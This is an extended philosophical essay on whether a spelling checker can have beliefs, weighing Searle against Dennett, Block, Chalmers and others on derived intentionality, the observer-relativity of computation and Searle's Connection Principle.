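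Now suppose someone ships the machine to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued between 1966 and 1984 came from American mints, which struck them from the same stock as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. The same internal state now means something different, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

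Dennett then asks what state Q means when the first customer in Panama inserts a coin. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, he says, then the machine correctly identifies one on its first day. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response means nothing, but later ones acquire a meaning once someone puts the machine to use. He thinks there is no further fact about what the state "really" means that we could find by examining the machine.

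A red line can change its meaning in the same way. Suppose a publisher in London moves a computer to its Chicago office, and the checker on it has a British word list that contains "colour" but not "color". A red line under "color" correctly indicated a misspelling in London, but it is a false alarm in Chicago, where everyone writes American English, even though nobody has changed the program or the list.

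Searle can accept all of this, because these are cases of derived intentionality. He disagrees with Dennett about people. Dennett imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for the explosive gas they sometimes find in their marshes, which so far has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a similar gas, and they call it "glug" too. They have made a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of this broader kind. They know no chemistry and have never had a reason to distinguish the two gases. Dennett concludes that nothing settles what they mean, just as nothing may settle what the coin detector's state means.

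We can ask the same about Ruth. Suppose that she grew up in London, has never heard that Americans spell differently, and believes that "color" is misspelled. Does she believe that it is wrong in British English, which is true, or wrong in English everywhere, which is false? If she has never thought about it, it isn't obvious that there is an answer. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that every belief has perfectly definite content. But a belief can exist without perfectly definite content, just as a hill can exist without an exact edge. The problem doesn't show that Ruth has no belief about "color", or that her colleagues decide what she believes.

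### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's second thought experiment is about where intentionality comes from. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years. If you leave it in one place, someone may build a road there. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move about, find energy and avoid danger while you sleep.

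You can't foresee everything, so you design the robot to make its own plans and learn from its errors. It may have to compete or form alliances with other people's robots. To do this, it will need to monitor its internal states, and it will be able to report on them. It might take up projects you would hate, perhaps because another robot has talked it into them. Yet on the view Dennett is attacking, the robot has no original intentionality, because you built it to serve your purposes.

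Dennett then points out that we are in much the same position. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes animals, including people, as "survival machines" that natural selection has shaped to preserve genes. If the robot's intentionality is derived because its design serves its owner, ours must be derived too, because our design serves our genes. Dennett knows that genes don't literally want anything and that natural selection has no foresight, but he thinks selection can still favour a design for a reason, as it favoured hearts because they pump blood and not because of the sound they make. His later article *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* credits Darwin with discovering that a process can produce a perfect machine without knowing how to make one.

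Dennett draws two conclusions that he expects many philosophers to dislike. The first is that if people are products of design in this sense, they have no special authority about what their own thoughts mean. The second is that when biologists have equally good grounds for different accounts of what some part of us is for, there is no further fact about which account is right, so there is also no fact about what the corresponding thought means.

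### Can meaning come from natural selection?

Searle had already identified the basic disagreement in a 1982 exchange of letters with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, where he wrote that Dennett believes nothing literally has intrinsic intentional states. Dennett later quoted the remark as a fair description of his view. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle answers the argument from natural selection with his own account of evolution. A growth hormone makes green plants turn their leaves towards the sun, and plants that do this tend to survive and reproduce. They don't turn their leaves *in order to* survive, and Searle thinks that this explanation leaves no purpose to explain.

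If he is right, natural selection has no intentionality to pass on. The French sentence gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts to express. Natural selection has no thoughts, so it can't give Ruth's beliefs their meaning in this way. Dennett himself asks how something literal could depend on something metaphorical. He takes this problem as a reason to give up the distinction, but we could equally conclude that our intentionality isn't derived in Searle's sense.

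The word "derived" is ambiguous here. Ruth's ability to have beliefs derives from natural selection in the sense that evolution explains how she came to have it. Her ability to digest food derives from natural selection too, but nobody would say that her digestion is only derived. When Searle says that the meaning of a red mark is derived, he means that it depends on how people use or interpret the mark. Evolution may explain why Ruth has a brain that can form beliefs, but that doesn't mean evolution uses or interprets those beliefs.

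The robot is also a problem for anyone who claims that *no* artefact could have original intentionality, however sophisticated. Dennett attributes this claim to his opponents, but Searle doesn't make it. He thinks people could in principle build a conscious machine, perhaps even from silicon, if it duplicated the powers by which brains cause consciousness. Such a machine could have intrinsic intentionality even though someone had designed it for a purpose. He denies that intelligent behaviour is enough to give the robot intrinsic intentionality. In the 1982 exchange he compared steam and electric locomotives, which can pull the same train at the same speed although they work differently inside.

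But Searle's answer raises a problem about biological functions. He thinks that natural selection has no purposes, so he concludes that the heart has no function apart from its causal relations, and that people single out some of these because they value them. Dennett objects that on this view an aeroplane's wings are really for flying but an eagle's are not. It would also follow that a biologist who called eagles' wings adaptations for flight would be no closer to the truth than one who called them racks for displaying feathers. Searle could reply that wings helped the eagle's ancestors survive by enabling them to fly, and that this is a plain causal fact. But then, as some philosophers think, such facts might also be enough to give an animal's internal states a function and a content without anyone assigning them.

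### If Dennett is right

If Dennett is right that nobody has original intentionality, we can't distinguish Ruth's belief from the red mark by calling her belief's content original and the mark's meaning derived. Both would get their content from what something is for. There would still be a large difference between them. The staff of the Chicago office can change what a red line means by agreeing on it, but they can't change what Ruth believes about "recieve" that way, because on Dennett's view her belief depends on how evolution has shaped people like her and on how she deals with words and the rest of the world.

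Ruth can also do much more than the checker. She can ask whether the dictionary is out of date, notice that a character in a story is supposed to misspell a word, or explain her correction to a friend. A list-based spelling checker marks strings that aren't in its list, much as a coin detector accepts coins. Dennett thinks that people are enormously more sophisticated than coin detectors, and the checker is much closer to the detector than to Ruth. If belief comes in degrees, the checker has at most a tiny degree of it compared with her.

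But Searle wanted a difference in kind. His first premise requires an observer-independent psychological fact, and he thinks Ruth's beliefs fully meet this requirement while the checker doesn't meet it at all. If Dennett is right, we must either say that even Ruth doesn't *literally* have beliefs or accept a less demanding account of belief. Dennett prefers the second option, which means the checker's lack of intrinsic intentionality is no longer a reason to deny that it believes anything, because Ruth lacks it too.

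The coin detector and robot examples don't refute Searle's claim that a state can be a belief only if it can become conscious. Even if that claim is true, evolution could have shaped all of Ruth's beliefs.

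## Whether computation itself depends on an observer

Searle thinks that a computer compares, looks up or calculates only relative to people who interpret its circuits that way. On this view, even a spelling checker's comparison of "recieve" with a list depends on an observer. Yet it seems a plain fact that the program made the comparison and found no match, whatever the red mark under the word means and whoever gives it that meaning. If Searle is right, the list and the lookup are not a real level between the checker's hardware and its behaviour, and premise 3 of his argument has the defence it lacked.

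### Objective facts that depend on people

Searle holds that a judgment about something that exists only in a mind, such as a pain or Ruth's belief, can be objectively true. He calls such a judgment epistemically objective, although the pain or belief is ontologically subjective. So he does not mean that anyone can decide for herself whether a program is a spelling checker.

Judgments about observer-relative things can be objective too. Searle's review counts money and marriage among these things, according to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A banknote is still money if one shopper has a low opinion of it, but it would stop being money if nobody accepted it any more. Similarly, the New York Review of Books (NYRB) would not exist without readers, writers and editors, yet Searle writes that "it is an objective fact that the NYRB exists",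 as quoted in Toilet Philosopher's *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014).

"This program is a spelling checker" can be objectively true, even though being a spelling checker depends on users. Nothing would be a spelling checker if people had never settled on spellings. But if a firm sold a program as a spelling checker and it underlined words at random, it would not be one, whatever the firm thought, and a court could order a refund.

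### The pocket calculator

Searle says the same about computing. The word "computer" originally meant a person who did calculations, and he thinks that only such people compute in the literal sense. *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence, almost, but not quite [biology]* reprints a passage in which he writes that when he adds 2 and 2 to get 4, his computation is "observer independent, intrinsic, original, and real". He says that when his pocket calculator does the sum, the changes in its electronic states are real too, but they are a computation only because people can interpret them as one. He adds that there is "no psychological reality at all" to what happens in the calculator.

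Someone could agree that the calculator has no psychology and still think that it adds. A sewing machine, unlike a tailor, doesn't know what it is doing or want the seam to hold, but it joins the cloth whether or not anyone regards it as sewing. Searle needs a reason to think that adding and comparing differ from sewing in this respect.

Searle's wording also leaves it unclear how much computation depends on people. He says that changes in a machine's circuits are computations only relative to "some actual or possible consciousness" that can interpret them. If a *possible* interpreter is enough, a laptop left running after the last human died would still be computing. A stone on an empty planet is visible in much the same sense, because someone could see it if they were there. But it is visible because of its surface, not because of anyone's attitude. His claim is interesting only if computation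 depends on what people actually do or have done.

### Food, timetables and borders

Floridi's letter to The New York Review of Books attacked the division between relative and absolute that underlies this claim. Besides food, he gave the example of a train timetable, which is informative only if there is the right kind of message and the right kind of receiver. He thought it naive to force information into one category or the other, just as it would be naive to insist that the line where two countries meet belongs to only one of them.

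Searle answered, without discussing food, that "information" can mean either the observer-independent kind in a conscious mind or the derivative kind in books and computers.

Floridi's examples don't all support him. Grass nourishes a cow whatever anyone thinks, but the border between France and Spain, which is also relational, exists only because people recognise it. The timetable is like the border, since its ink marks carry information about trains only because people use them that way. Calling computation relational therefore doesn't settle whether comparing a word with a list depends on people, as the border does, or happens regardless of what they think, as the cow's nourishment does. Searle's reasons for thinking that it resembles the border come from an argument he had published in 1990.

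### Two arguments about symbols

That argument is easy to confuse with Searle's more famous one, the Chinese room, which he published in 1980. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese is locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to pass out correct answers. They think someone in the room knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of it. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, because a computer running the same program has nothing that the man lacks. He argues that manipulating symbols by their shapes (syntax) does not by itself give them meaning (semantics).

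The Chinese room takes it for granted that computers manipulate symbols. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, withdraws this assumption and says that he should have seen the mistake ten years earlier. His target was the view that the brain is a digital computer, but the argument covers machines too:

1. Following Alan Turing, people define computation as operations on symbols, such as changing a 0 to a 1 when a program requires it.
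2. Nobody who opens a computer finds 0s and 1s inside. There are only physical states that people can treat as 0s and 1s.
3. Almost anything could supply such states, including cogs, water pipes and trained pigeons.
4. Being a symbol is therefore not a physical feature, as having mass is. Something is a symbol only relative to someone who treats it as one.
5. So nothing is a computer solely because of its physics.

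Searle expects the reply that many ordinary things, such as carburettors, can be made of different materials without depending on observers. He answers that we define a carburettor by its physical effect, so only materials that can produce that effect will do. But we define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s, he says, so their physics matters only in allowing that assignment.

### The wall that runs WordStar

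Searle thinks that if any object that allows the right assignment is a computer, then everything is one. He says the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its vast number of molecules has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he says, it is running every program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued for something similar in 1988. Shagrir explains in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that Putnam set out to prove that every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for passing from one to the next.

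For example, we can divide the spelling checker's treatment of "recieve" into four stages: it receives the string, searches the list, finds no match and displays a mark. Suppose we also record the exact arrangement of the wall's molecules at four successive moments. The arrangements will all differ, because molecules never stop moving. We can call the first arrangement "receiving the string", the second "searching the list", and so on. Under this description, the wall has gone through the same stages as the checker, in the same order.

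But the checker would have responded differently if Ruth had typed "receive". Typing a different word on the laptop wouldn't have changed the wall's molecules in any relevant way, and the description of the wall covers only the four arrangements that actually occurred. That description fits only one of the 26⁷, or about eight billion, possible strings of seven lowercase letters, whereas a list-based checker is set up to pass or mark each of them.

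The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, rejects Putnam's argument for this kind of reason. He holds that a system implements a program only if it passes reliably from state to state and would have made the program's other transitions if it had been in other states or received other inputs. Statements about what would have happened are called counterfactuals. Many programs also have states made up of parts, and a system that implements one needs matching parts that affect one another in the right way. The checker holds the typed string in one place and the list in another, and a change in either can change the result. The four labels on the wall each apply to the whole wall rather than to separate parts of it.

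Chalmers (1995) points out that if everything implemented every computation, no computation could be enough for having a mind, unless practically everything had one.

*Caio Petroncini's Shortform*, a forum post, identifies what Petroncini considers a more obvious fault. Engineers decide which voltages in a processor count as which digits before anyone runs a program, and they use the same assignment for every program. We can label the wall's states only afterwards, when we already know what the program did. To call the third arrangement "finding no match", we must first find out that "recieve" is not on the list. Ruth can learn something new about her spelling from the laptop but not from the wall, because whoever labels the wall has to do all the checking.

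In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers by defending a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that, over a limited time, every such physical system implements the *trace* of a program, meaning the sequence of states the program goes through on one particular input. This may matter in debates about consciousness, since it is puzzling how things that never happened could affect what someone feels now. It matters less for spelling. A video of Ruth's screen that shows a red line appearing under "recieve" contains a trace of the checking, but it doesn't check spelling, because it would show the same line whatever anyone typed.

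Ronald Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, likewise objects that we should look for a system whose parts are disposed to affect one another, rather than consider a slice of the wall's history in isolation. He also passes on a referee's suggestion that we distinguish the capacity to implement a program from actually implementing it. The wall may have states that could be matched with WordStar's, but a machine runs WordStar only if a physical store of the program interacts with the rest of the machine. Unlike a laptop, the wall has no such store.

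These replies answer the wall example, but Searle had anticipated them. He said in 1990 that a better definition of computation could probably exclude the wall by requiring causal relations between a program's states. By 1992 he said there must be enough causal structure to support counterfactuals, which is very close to Chalmers's requirement. He thought none of this solved the real problem, which is that something is a symbol only relative to an observer.

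### Swapping 0 and 1

A simple circuit shows why the difficulty remains. Suppose it has two inputs and one output, and the output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1, low as 0 | Reading high as 0, low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| High, low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
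| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

Suppose a circuit outputs high voltage only when both inputs are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the circuit computes "and", because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0 and low for 1, the same circuit computes "or", because it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings hold for every possible input, so they both meet Chalmers's requirement that a system would also give the right outputs for inputs it doesn't actually receive. That requirement therefore can't determine which reading is correct, and engineers choose one. Shagrir thinks that when one system implements several computations at once, it counts against the view that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind.

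Computers usually store the letter "r" as 01110010. If we swap the two digits throughout the spelling checker, we read the same voltages as 10001101. But the swap affects the typed string and the list equally, so it doesn't change which patterns match. Under either reading, the machine displays a red line when the typed pattern matches nothing on the list.

The description "it compared the word with a list" depends partly on people, who decide that a certain pattern stands for "r" and that a string of such patterns is an English word. Whether the incoming pattern matched a stored one doesn't depend on them. We could define a class of machines that light up a red line whenever an incoming pattern fails to match any stored pattern, and the definition wouldn't mention 0s, 1s or words. It would define the machines by their physical effect, as we define a carburettor. A wall couldn't meet this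 definition, though a machine made of pigeons could if the pigeons were reliable enough.

Searle could accept that the matching is real and still deny that it is computing. He allows that scientists might discover a pattern of events in his brain with the same structure as a text editor running on his computer. But he says the pattern counts as a computation only if someone assigns it a computational interpretation. He compares this to finding chair-shaped objects in nature, which wouldn't be functioning as chairs until someone used or regarded them as chairs.

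If "computation" means a pattern together with an interpretation, computation needs an interpreter by definition. But then Searle's claim is much less damaging to the idea that the checker has a real level between its hardware and its behaviour, because the pattern that explains the red mark exists without the interpretation.

Searle has an answer to this as well. People do say that a machine behaves as it does because it is running one program and not another, and he compares this to saying that a book begins with happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. He thinks such explanations refer indirectly to what an author or programmer intended. But suppose a fault in the laptop's memory flips one bit and changes the stored word "receive" to "receave". The checker starts marking "receive" as misspelled and accepting "receave". Nobody intended this, and the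 programmer may be baffled by it. The checker behaves differently because the stored pattern changed, and that explanation would be right even if nobody ever found it.

### What "intrinsic" rules out

Part of the trouble comes from the word "intrinsic", which Endicott says Searle uses in at least three ways. When Searle says that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, he sometimes means that a machine's physical properties don't determine its syntax. Sometimes he means that we can't define syntax in the vocabulary of physics. Most often, he means that syntax is only derived, as-if or observer-relative, rather than real.

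Something can lack a definition in physics without depending on an observer. John Preston makes this point about organs in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*: a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as a pump, even if physics alone can't define "pump". In the same way, "matches an entry on the list" may have no definition in terms of particles and still describe something that happens in a laptop regardless of what anyone thinks.

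Graham White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, argues that Searle confuses needing a particular set of concepts with needing an observer. His best example is a melting ice cube. Physicists explain the melting by an increase in entropy, which they define using quantities such as temperature and pressure. People chose these quantities because they can't follow every molecule. If they had chosen others, they would describe the melting differently, but the ice would still melt, even with nobody watching. White also uses the example of DNA, in which groups of three chemical units stand for amino acids. Nothing about a particular group makes it stand for one amino acid and not another, so the code is arbitrary, much as the meanings assigned to voltages in a computer are. Yet cells used this code to build proteins long before anyone knew about it.

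Searle could say that DNA "stands for" amino acids only figuratively, since all that happens is chemistry. That may be right about meaning, but it doesn't support his claim that computation depends on an observer, because an arbitrary pattern can evidently control what a system does without anyone interpreting it.

In *Models, maps and metaphors*, Yasemin Erden defends Searle with Immanuel Kant's idea that applying a concept to an object always requires an observer. But people also apply a concept when they call something a mountain. If needing a concept made computation observer-relative, it would make mountains observer-relative too, and Searle's distinction between what depends on an observer and what doesn't would disappear.

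### Literal computing that people made possible

Preston takes a position between Searle and his critics. He thinks that computers literally compute, but that they do so because the engineers who design them assign 0 to one kind of electronic state and 1 to another. The engineers can choose either state for 0, but they must be consistent. Without such an assignment, he says, nobody could correctly think of a device as a computer.

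He therefore rejects the term "observer-relative". Whether a laptop computes depends on a historical act that somebody either did or didn't perform, not on anyone observing the laptop or thinking that it computes. Preston compares this with currency. Whether a piece of paper is a five-pound note is an objective matter, but it depends on what a central bank did. Once the bank has issued the note, someone who fails to recognise it doesn't turn it into waste paper. Similarly, Ruth's laptop is computing even if she believes that a tiny clerk inside it reads her letters.

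This improves on Searle's account because it explains how engineers can be wrong about what a machine is computing, which would be hard to understand if their present interpretation determined what it computes. It also fits the circuit that can be described as computing either "and" or "or", because the designers' assignment determines which one it computes.

Preston goes further and says that computation is not an intrinsic property of machines. He seems right about which digits or letters a machine is processing, but less clearly right about the matching. Suppose that lightning struck a scrapyard and produced an exact copy of Ruth's laptop. Nobody has assigned anything to its states, so on Preston's view it isn't yet a computer. But it would draw a red line under "recieve" for the same reason as the original. Preston might say that calling this "computation" extends the concept, as he thinks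 scientists do when they speak of computation in nature. *Computational Implementation* (2016) starts by defining a computational model as one that describes a system that reliably conforms to a finite set of mechanical instructions. The copy would fit this definition without any extension. Its behaviour depends little on which usage we choose.

### What follows for belief and desire

Suppose the lookup is observer-independent. Then the checker really does match patterns against a list, and premise 3 is false if it means that there are only hardware and behaviour. But the conclusion that the checker has no beliefs or desires would be unaffected, because it rests on premises 1 and 4, which are not about computation. The Chinese room argument would also be unaffected, because it is based on the assumption that computers really manipulate symbols, and its conclusion is only that this isn't enough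 for understanding.

Searle would lose a quick way to dismiss his opponents. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that having a belief consists in being in the right kind of computational state. If every computational state were observer-relative, premise 1 would rule out this view, because a belief has to be observer-independent. If computational states are real whatever anyone thinks, Searle has to show that being in the right kind of state is still not enough for belief, and his opponents would have to show that the lookup in a spelling checker is a state of that kind.

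Even if Searle is right about computation, it doesn't follow that the checker believes and wants nothing. He says we can describe anything in terms of 0s and 1s, which includes Ruth's brain. Describing her brain this way doesn't remove her belief that "recieve" is misspelled or her wish to correct it. She has them because of something else about her brain. At most, his argument could show that computing doesn't give a machine beliefs or desires. To show that nothing else about the checker's circuits does, he needs his claim that a mental state must be able to become conscious.

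## Unconscious beliefs and nonconscious processes

One objection to tying the mind to consciousness is that people keep their beliefs while they sleep. Ruth still believes that "receive" has its "e" before its "i" when she is in a dreamless sleep. If she can have that belief without consciousness, it is hard to see why a lack of consciousness should prevent a spelling checker from having beliefs.

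The philosopher Thomas Nagel put the worry in general terms in his 1993 review of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* for The New York Review of Books. You have probably believed for years that there is a leaning tower in Pisa, though you rarely think about it. So perhaps the belief is just a physical state of your brain, and consciousness is a "tint" that it sometimes takes on. If so, a machine's state could be a belief without ever being conscious.

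### Sleepers and nerve fibres

Searle replies that a state can fail to be conscious in two very different ways, which he calls *unconscious* and *nonconscious*. A man in a dreamless sleep still believes that Washington is the capital of the United States. This belief is unconscious, because he could wake up and think it. His nerve fibres also have sheaths of myelin, a fatty substance they need to carry signals properly. The myelin is nonconscious, because the condition of a sheath isn't something anyone could think or feel in that way. Even if he could somehow feel his myelin, the feeling would be a mental state and the myelin would not.

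He doesn't count something as unconscious merely because nobody is paying attention to it. He once drove to his office thinking about philosophy, and says he must have been conscious of the traffic, since otherwise he would have crashed. A typist who changes "teh" to "the" while planning her next sentence may also be conscious of the correction, but only at the edge of her attention.

Searle's real target was cognitive science. *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory* cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that cognitive science is fun because it discovers deeply unconscious mental states. Dennett's example is the "primal sketch" that the vision scientist David Marr thought the brain makes of an object in the early stages of seeing it. Nobody can call up this sketch the way they can a memory of their childhood home. For Searle, the signalling that produces the sketch is therefore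 nonconscious, and calling it a representation is at best a metaphor.

So Searle applies the same standard to machines and to processes in the brain. When Ruth reads "recieve", her brain has to pick out the strokes and sort them into letters before she can notice the mistake. On his view, these processes don't believe or infer anything, and neither does the checker.

But naming the two cases doesn't explain why the difference matters. While Ruth sleeps, her brain stores something that will lead her to correct "recieve" tomorrow, and her closed laptop stores something that will lead it to mark the same misspelling. Searle needs to say why only the first is a belief.

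### The argument from aspects

His answer is the Connection Principle, the thesis that every unconscious mental state must be accessible in principle to consciousness. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argued for it in six steps. His 1992 book uses seven:

1. Intrinsic intentionality differs from as-if intentionality, and only intrinsic intentionality is mental.
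2. Unconscious beliefs and desires have intrinsic intentionality. The sleeper literally believes that Washington is the capital.
3. Every state with intrinsic intentionality has an "aspectual shape", which means that it represents its object under some aspects and not others.
4. Facts about behaviour or nerve cells, described as such, never amount to a state's having one aspect and not another.
5. When someone is completely unconscious, there are only facts about nerve cells.
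6. An unconscious state can therefore have an aspect only by being a possible conscious thought or experience.
7. So what exists in the sleeper is a feature of his brain that can cause conscious thoughts with that aspect.

Searle illustrates the third step with a man who wants a glass of water but doesn't want a glass of H₂O, perhaps because he has never heard of H₂O. Water and H₂O are the same substance, but he thinks of it only as water.

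The man's behaviour can't make it true that he wants water but not H₂O, since anything he does to get water is also a way of getting H₂O. If we ask him whether he wants H₂O and he says no, his answer helps only if he means by "H₂O" what we mean by it, and his behaviour doesn't settle that either. Searle then imagines a perfect "brain-o-scope" that shows which pattern of neural firing goes with wanting water. A scientist using it would still have to infer the desire from the firing, using a law that connects the two.

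The last step compares an unconscious belief to bleach. We call the liquid in a bottle bleach because it can whiten things, even while it sits on a shelf. Likewise, something in Ruth's sleeping brain can produce a thought about spelling, even though she isn't having one. The laptop can produce a red line, but if it can't produce a conscious thought, then on this argument it has no belief.

### Is the argument sound?

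The argument depends mostly on step 4, whose claim about the brain is doubtful. Water is liquid even though a description of its molecules rolling over one another doesn't mention liquidity. In the same way, a desire for water could be present in the brain even though a description of nerve cells doesn't mention it.

Step 7 makes this harder for Searle. If the sleeper's brain can cause a thought about water and not one about H₂O, then something in it already makes the difference, and Searle needs a reason not to call this the unconscious state's aspect. Dennett raises much the same objection. He takes an aspect to be the description under which someone thinks of a thing, and finds no good reason in Searle's book to rule out unconscious descriptions. One theory that allows them is the language of thought, according to which the brain stores sentence-like strings of symbols. It might use one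 symbol for water and a compound of several for H₂O, and the difference would remain when the person fell asleep.

In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore say more bluntly that Searle's only argument is that he can't think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish real intentionality from the fake kind. This is a little unfair, since the steps about aspects do offer a reason. But step 6 does work by elimination, so it is only as good as the case against the alternatives. Step 5, which Hobbs dismissed as repetition, rules them out only if facts about nerve cells can't also be facts about aspects.

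There is also some tension between steps 2 and 7. Searle insists that we take unconscious beliefs and desires literally because they would otherwise explain nothing. One of his examples is a man who crawls around on the floor because a hypnotist told him to, though he sincerely says he is looking for his watch. The man's unconscious intention explains his crawling. Yet according to step 7, all that exists while he crawls is a brain state that *could* cause a conscious thought of obeying the hypnotist. That unused capacity doesn't cause the crawling. If the brain state causes it without that capacity, the intention seems to explain the crawling no better than a nonconscious process would.

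### Misspelled, unlisted or unmatched

A question like Searle's about water arises for the spelling checker. When it marks "recieve", we could say that it classes the string as a misspelling, as a string that isn't on the list, or as a sequence of bytes that matches no stored sequence. Each description fits everything a simple list-based checker does.

Ruth can believe that "Searle" is missing from a dictionary without believing that it is misspelled, and she may have no beliefs about bytes at all. The checker has only one state, the failed lookup, for all three of these possible beliefs. A programmer could make it display "misspelled" instead of "not in dictionary", but that would change the message without changing the lookup.

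Searle makes the same point about a water-seeking zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. We could program it to say that it wants water and not H₂O, but we would then have to ask what made its word "water" mean water. Searle borrows from W. V. O. Quine, who argued that all the facts about someone's verbal behaviour are compatible with rival translations. A word that we translate as "rabbit" might equally mean a stage in a rabbit's life. Searle thinks Quine's argument is right about zombies. He concludes that there is no fact about which aspect a zombie's states have, so they have no aspect and therefore no intentionality.

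Searle thinks that people escape this problem because they are conscious, but consciousness doesn't always make a thought's content definite. Even Ruth's conscious thought that "color" is wrong can leave open whether she means British English or all English. Searle can allow for this case, because he claims only that people's words and thoughts often have definite meanings. But if a belief doesn't need perfectly definite content, some indefiniteness in the checker's state doesn't show that it has no content. Searle has to show that nothing about the checker favours any of the three descriptions, and other accounts of content look for something that does.

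### Does it matter what we call mental?

The philosopher Ned Block replied to Searle's article in the same journal with *Consciousness and accessibility* (1990). He doubted that many cognitive scientists care whether the rules and states they study count as mental, since what matters to them is that these represent things. He didn't rely on this point, because he recognised that Searle's argument, if it works, also rules out unconscious representation.

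Searle's article does reject such representations, and it replaces them with mechanisms. When you turn your head, a reflex turns your eyes the other way and keeps the image steady. Searle would say that a mechanism produces these movements and that they are useful to the animal, not that the brain follows a rule about eye movements. He thinks many theories of vision and language likewise describe what a system achieves, and that the mechanism is a matter for neurophysiology. Nagel's review notes the surprising result that the device Noam Chomsky thinks lets children learn grammar would be a physical mechanism and not a set of unconscious rules.

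This may look like a change of vocabulary to a scientist, but it matters more for the spelling checker, because the question is whether the machine *believes* anything. A list can represent words without being a belief, so Block's remark about what interests cognitive scientists doesn't support the claim that the checker has beliefs.

### The blocked desire for water

Block's more damaging objection concerns the words "in principle". It starts from a case that Searle had raised against himself. Suppose that people want water exactly when their brains are in a certain configuration. Suppose also that some people have this configuration and go looking for water, but the way their brains are built, rather than any illness or injury, prevents them from ever becoming conscious of wanting it.

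These people seem to have an unconscious desire that can't become conscious, which would refute the Connection Principle. Searle answers that their brain state is of a kind that can cause a conscious desire for water, as it does in everyone else, but something blocks it from doing so in them. He compares them to patients with blindsight, who respond to things they say they can't see.

Many English speakers pronounce a hard "g" in "finger" but not in "singer". Their speech fits a rule that drops the hard "g" in words formed from verbs ending in "ng" and otherwise keeps it. They haven't simply memorised a list of words, because if you tell them that "to bling" means to look under tables, they will call a person who does it a "blinger", to rhyme with "singer". Block admits that this is only weak evidence that their brains contain the rule, but his example assumes that they do and that no speaker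 can become aware of using it. He calls these speakers the Less Conscious People and invents some More Conscious People for comparison.

The More Conscious People have the same brain state as ordinary speakers when they apply the rule, but they are aware of applying it. By Searle's reasoning, ordinary speakers must then have a blockage that hides the rule from them, so the rule is accessible in principle and can count as mental. Someone could tell a similar story about any process that Searle calls nonconscious, so his principle would exclude nothing.

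Searle could reply that the More Conscious People are imaginary, while real people do feel thirst. But then the blocked people's desire would depend on who else exists. If everyone who could feel thirst died out, the blocked people would go on looking for water as before, and it would be odd to say that they had stopped wanting it. Searle could say instead that the brain state in the More Conscious People isn't the same as ours, because it can do something that ours can't. But the brain state in people who feel thirst can also do something that the blocked people's can't.

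The same argument would work for a spelling checker. Imagine a conscious being with a circuit just like the checker's, who thinks "that's misspelled" whenever a lookup fails. We could then say that Ruth's laptop has the same state, but a blockage keeps it from becoming conscious. Nobody should accept this, but to reject it Searle needs a stricter account of "in principle", and a stricter account may imply that the blocked people don't have their desire either.

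### What "conscious" means

Block's last objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "conscious". Block (1995) later gave the standard terms for its two senses in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*. A state is *phenomenally* conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with a toothache. It is *access*-conscious if a person can use it to reason and to guide what she says and does.

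If Searle means access, his argument fails. Two brain states could be alike in themselves, including their aspects, even if only one was connected to the parts of the brain that control speech. Whether a state can be reported would then have no bearing on whether it has an aspect. Requiring access would also do little to rule out machines, since programmers can easily make a program report its own states.

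If Searle means experience, Block asks how he knows that the processes he calls nonconscious lack it. In a 1973 experiment by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, people heard a different recording in each ear and attended to only one. They could report little about the other recording beyond details like whether the voice was male or female. Yet its content affected how they understood ambiguous sentences in the recording they were following. Perhaps some part of the brain understood the ignored words and that understanding was experienced, but the information never reached the parts that control speech. Block doesn't claim that this happened, but he says that anyone who wants to reform cognitive science on the ground that it didn't must show that it didn't.

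Searle replies that his account has no access sense of consciousness. By consciousness he means the awareness that starts when you wake up and lasts until you fall into a dreamless sleep, including dreams. He also accuses Block of confusing things at the edge of attention with things that are wholly unconscious. This is a fair answer to Block's example of a driver who arrives at work and remembers nothing of the trip, and it may cover the ignored recording too. It doesn't answer the example of the pronunciation rule, which speakers can't become aware of however closely they attend to how they talk.

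### Content from experience

Several later philosophers have defended a view close to Searle's, known as the phenomenal intentionality theory. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that much of mental life has its content purely because of what it is like to undergo it. Uriah Kriegel and Angela Mendelovici have since developed their own versions. Supporters often point to ambiguous sentences. "Ruth checked the proofs" may be about printed pages or about mathematics, and the two readings feel different although the letters are the same.

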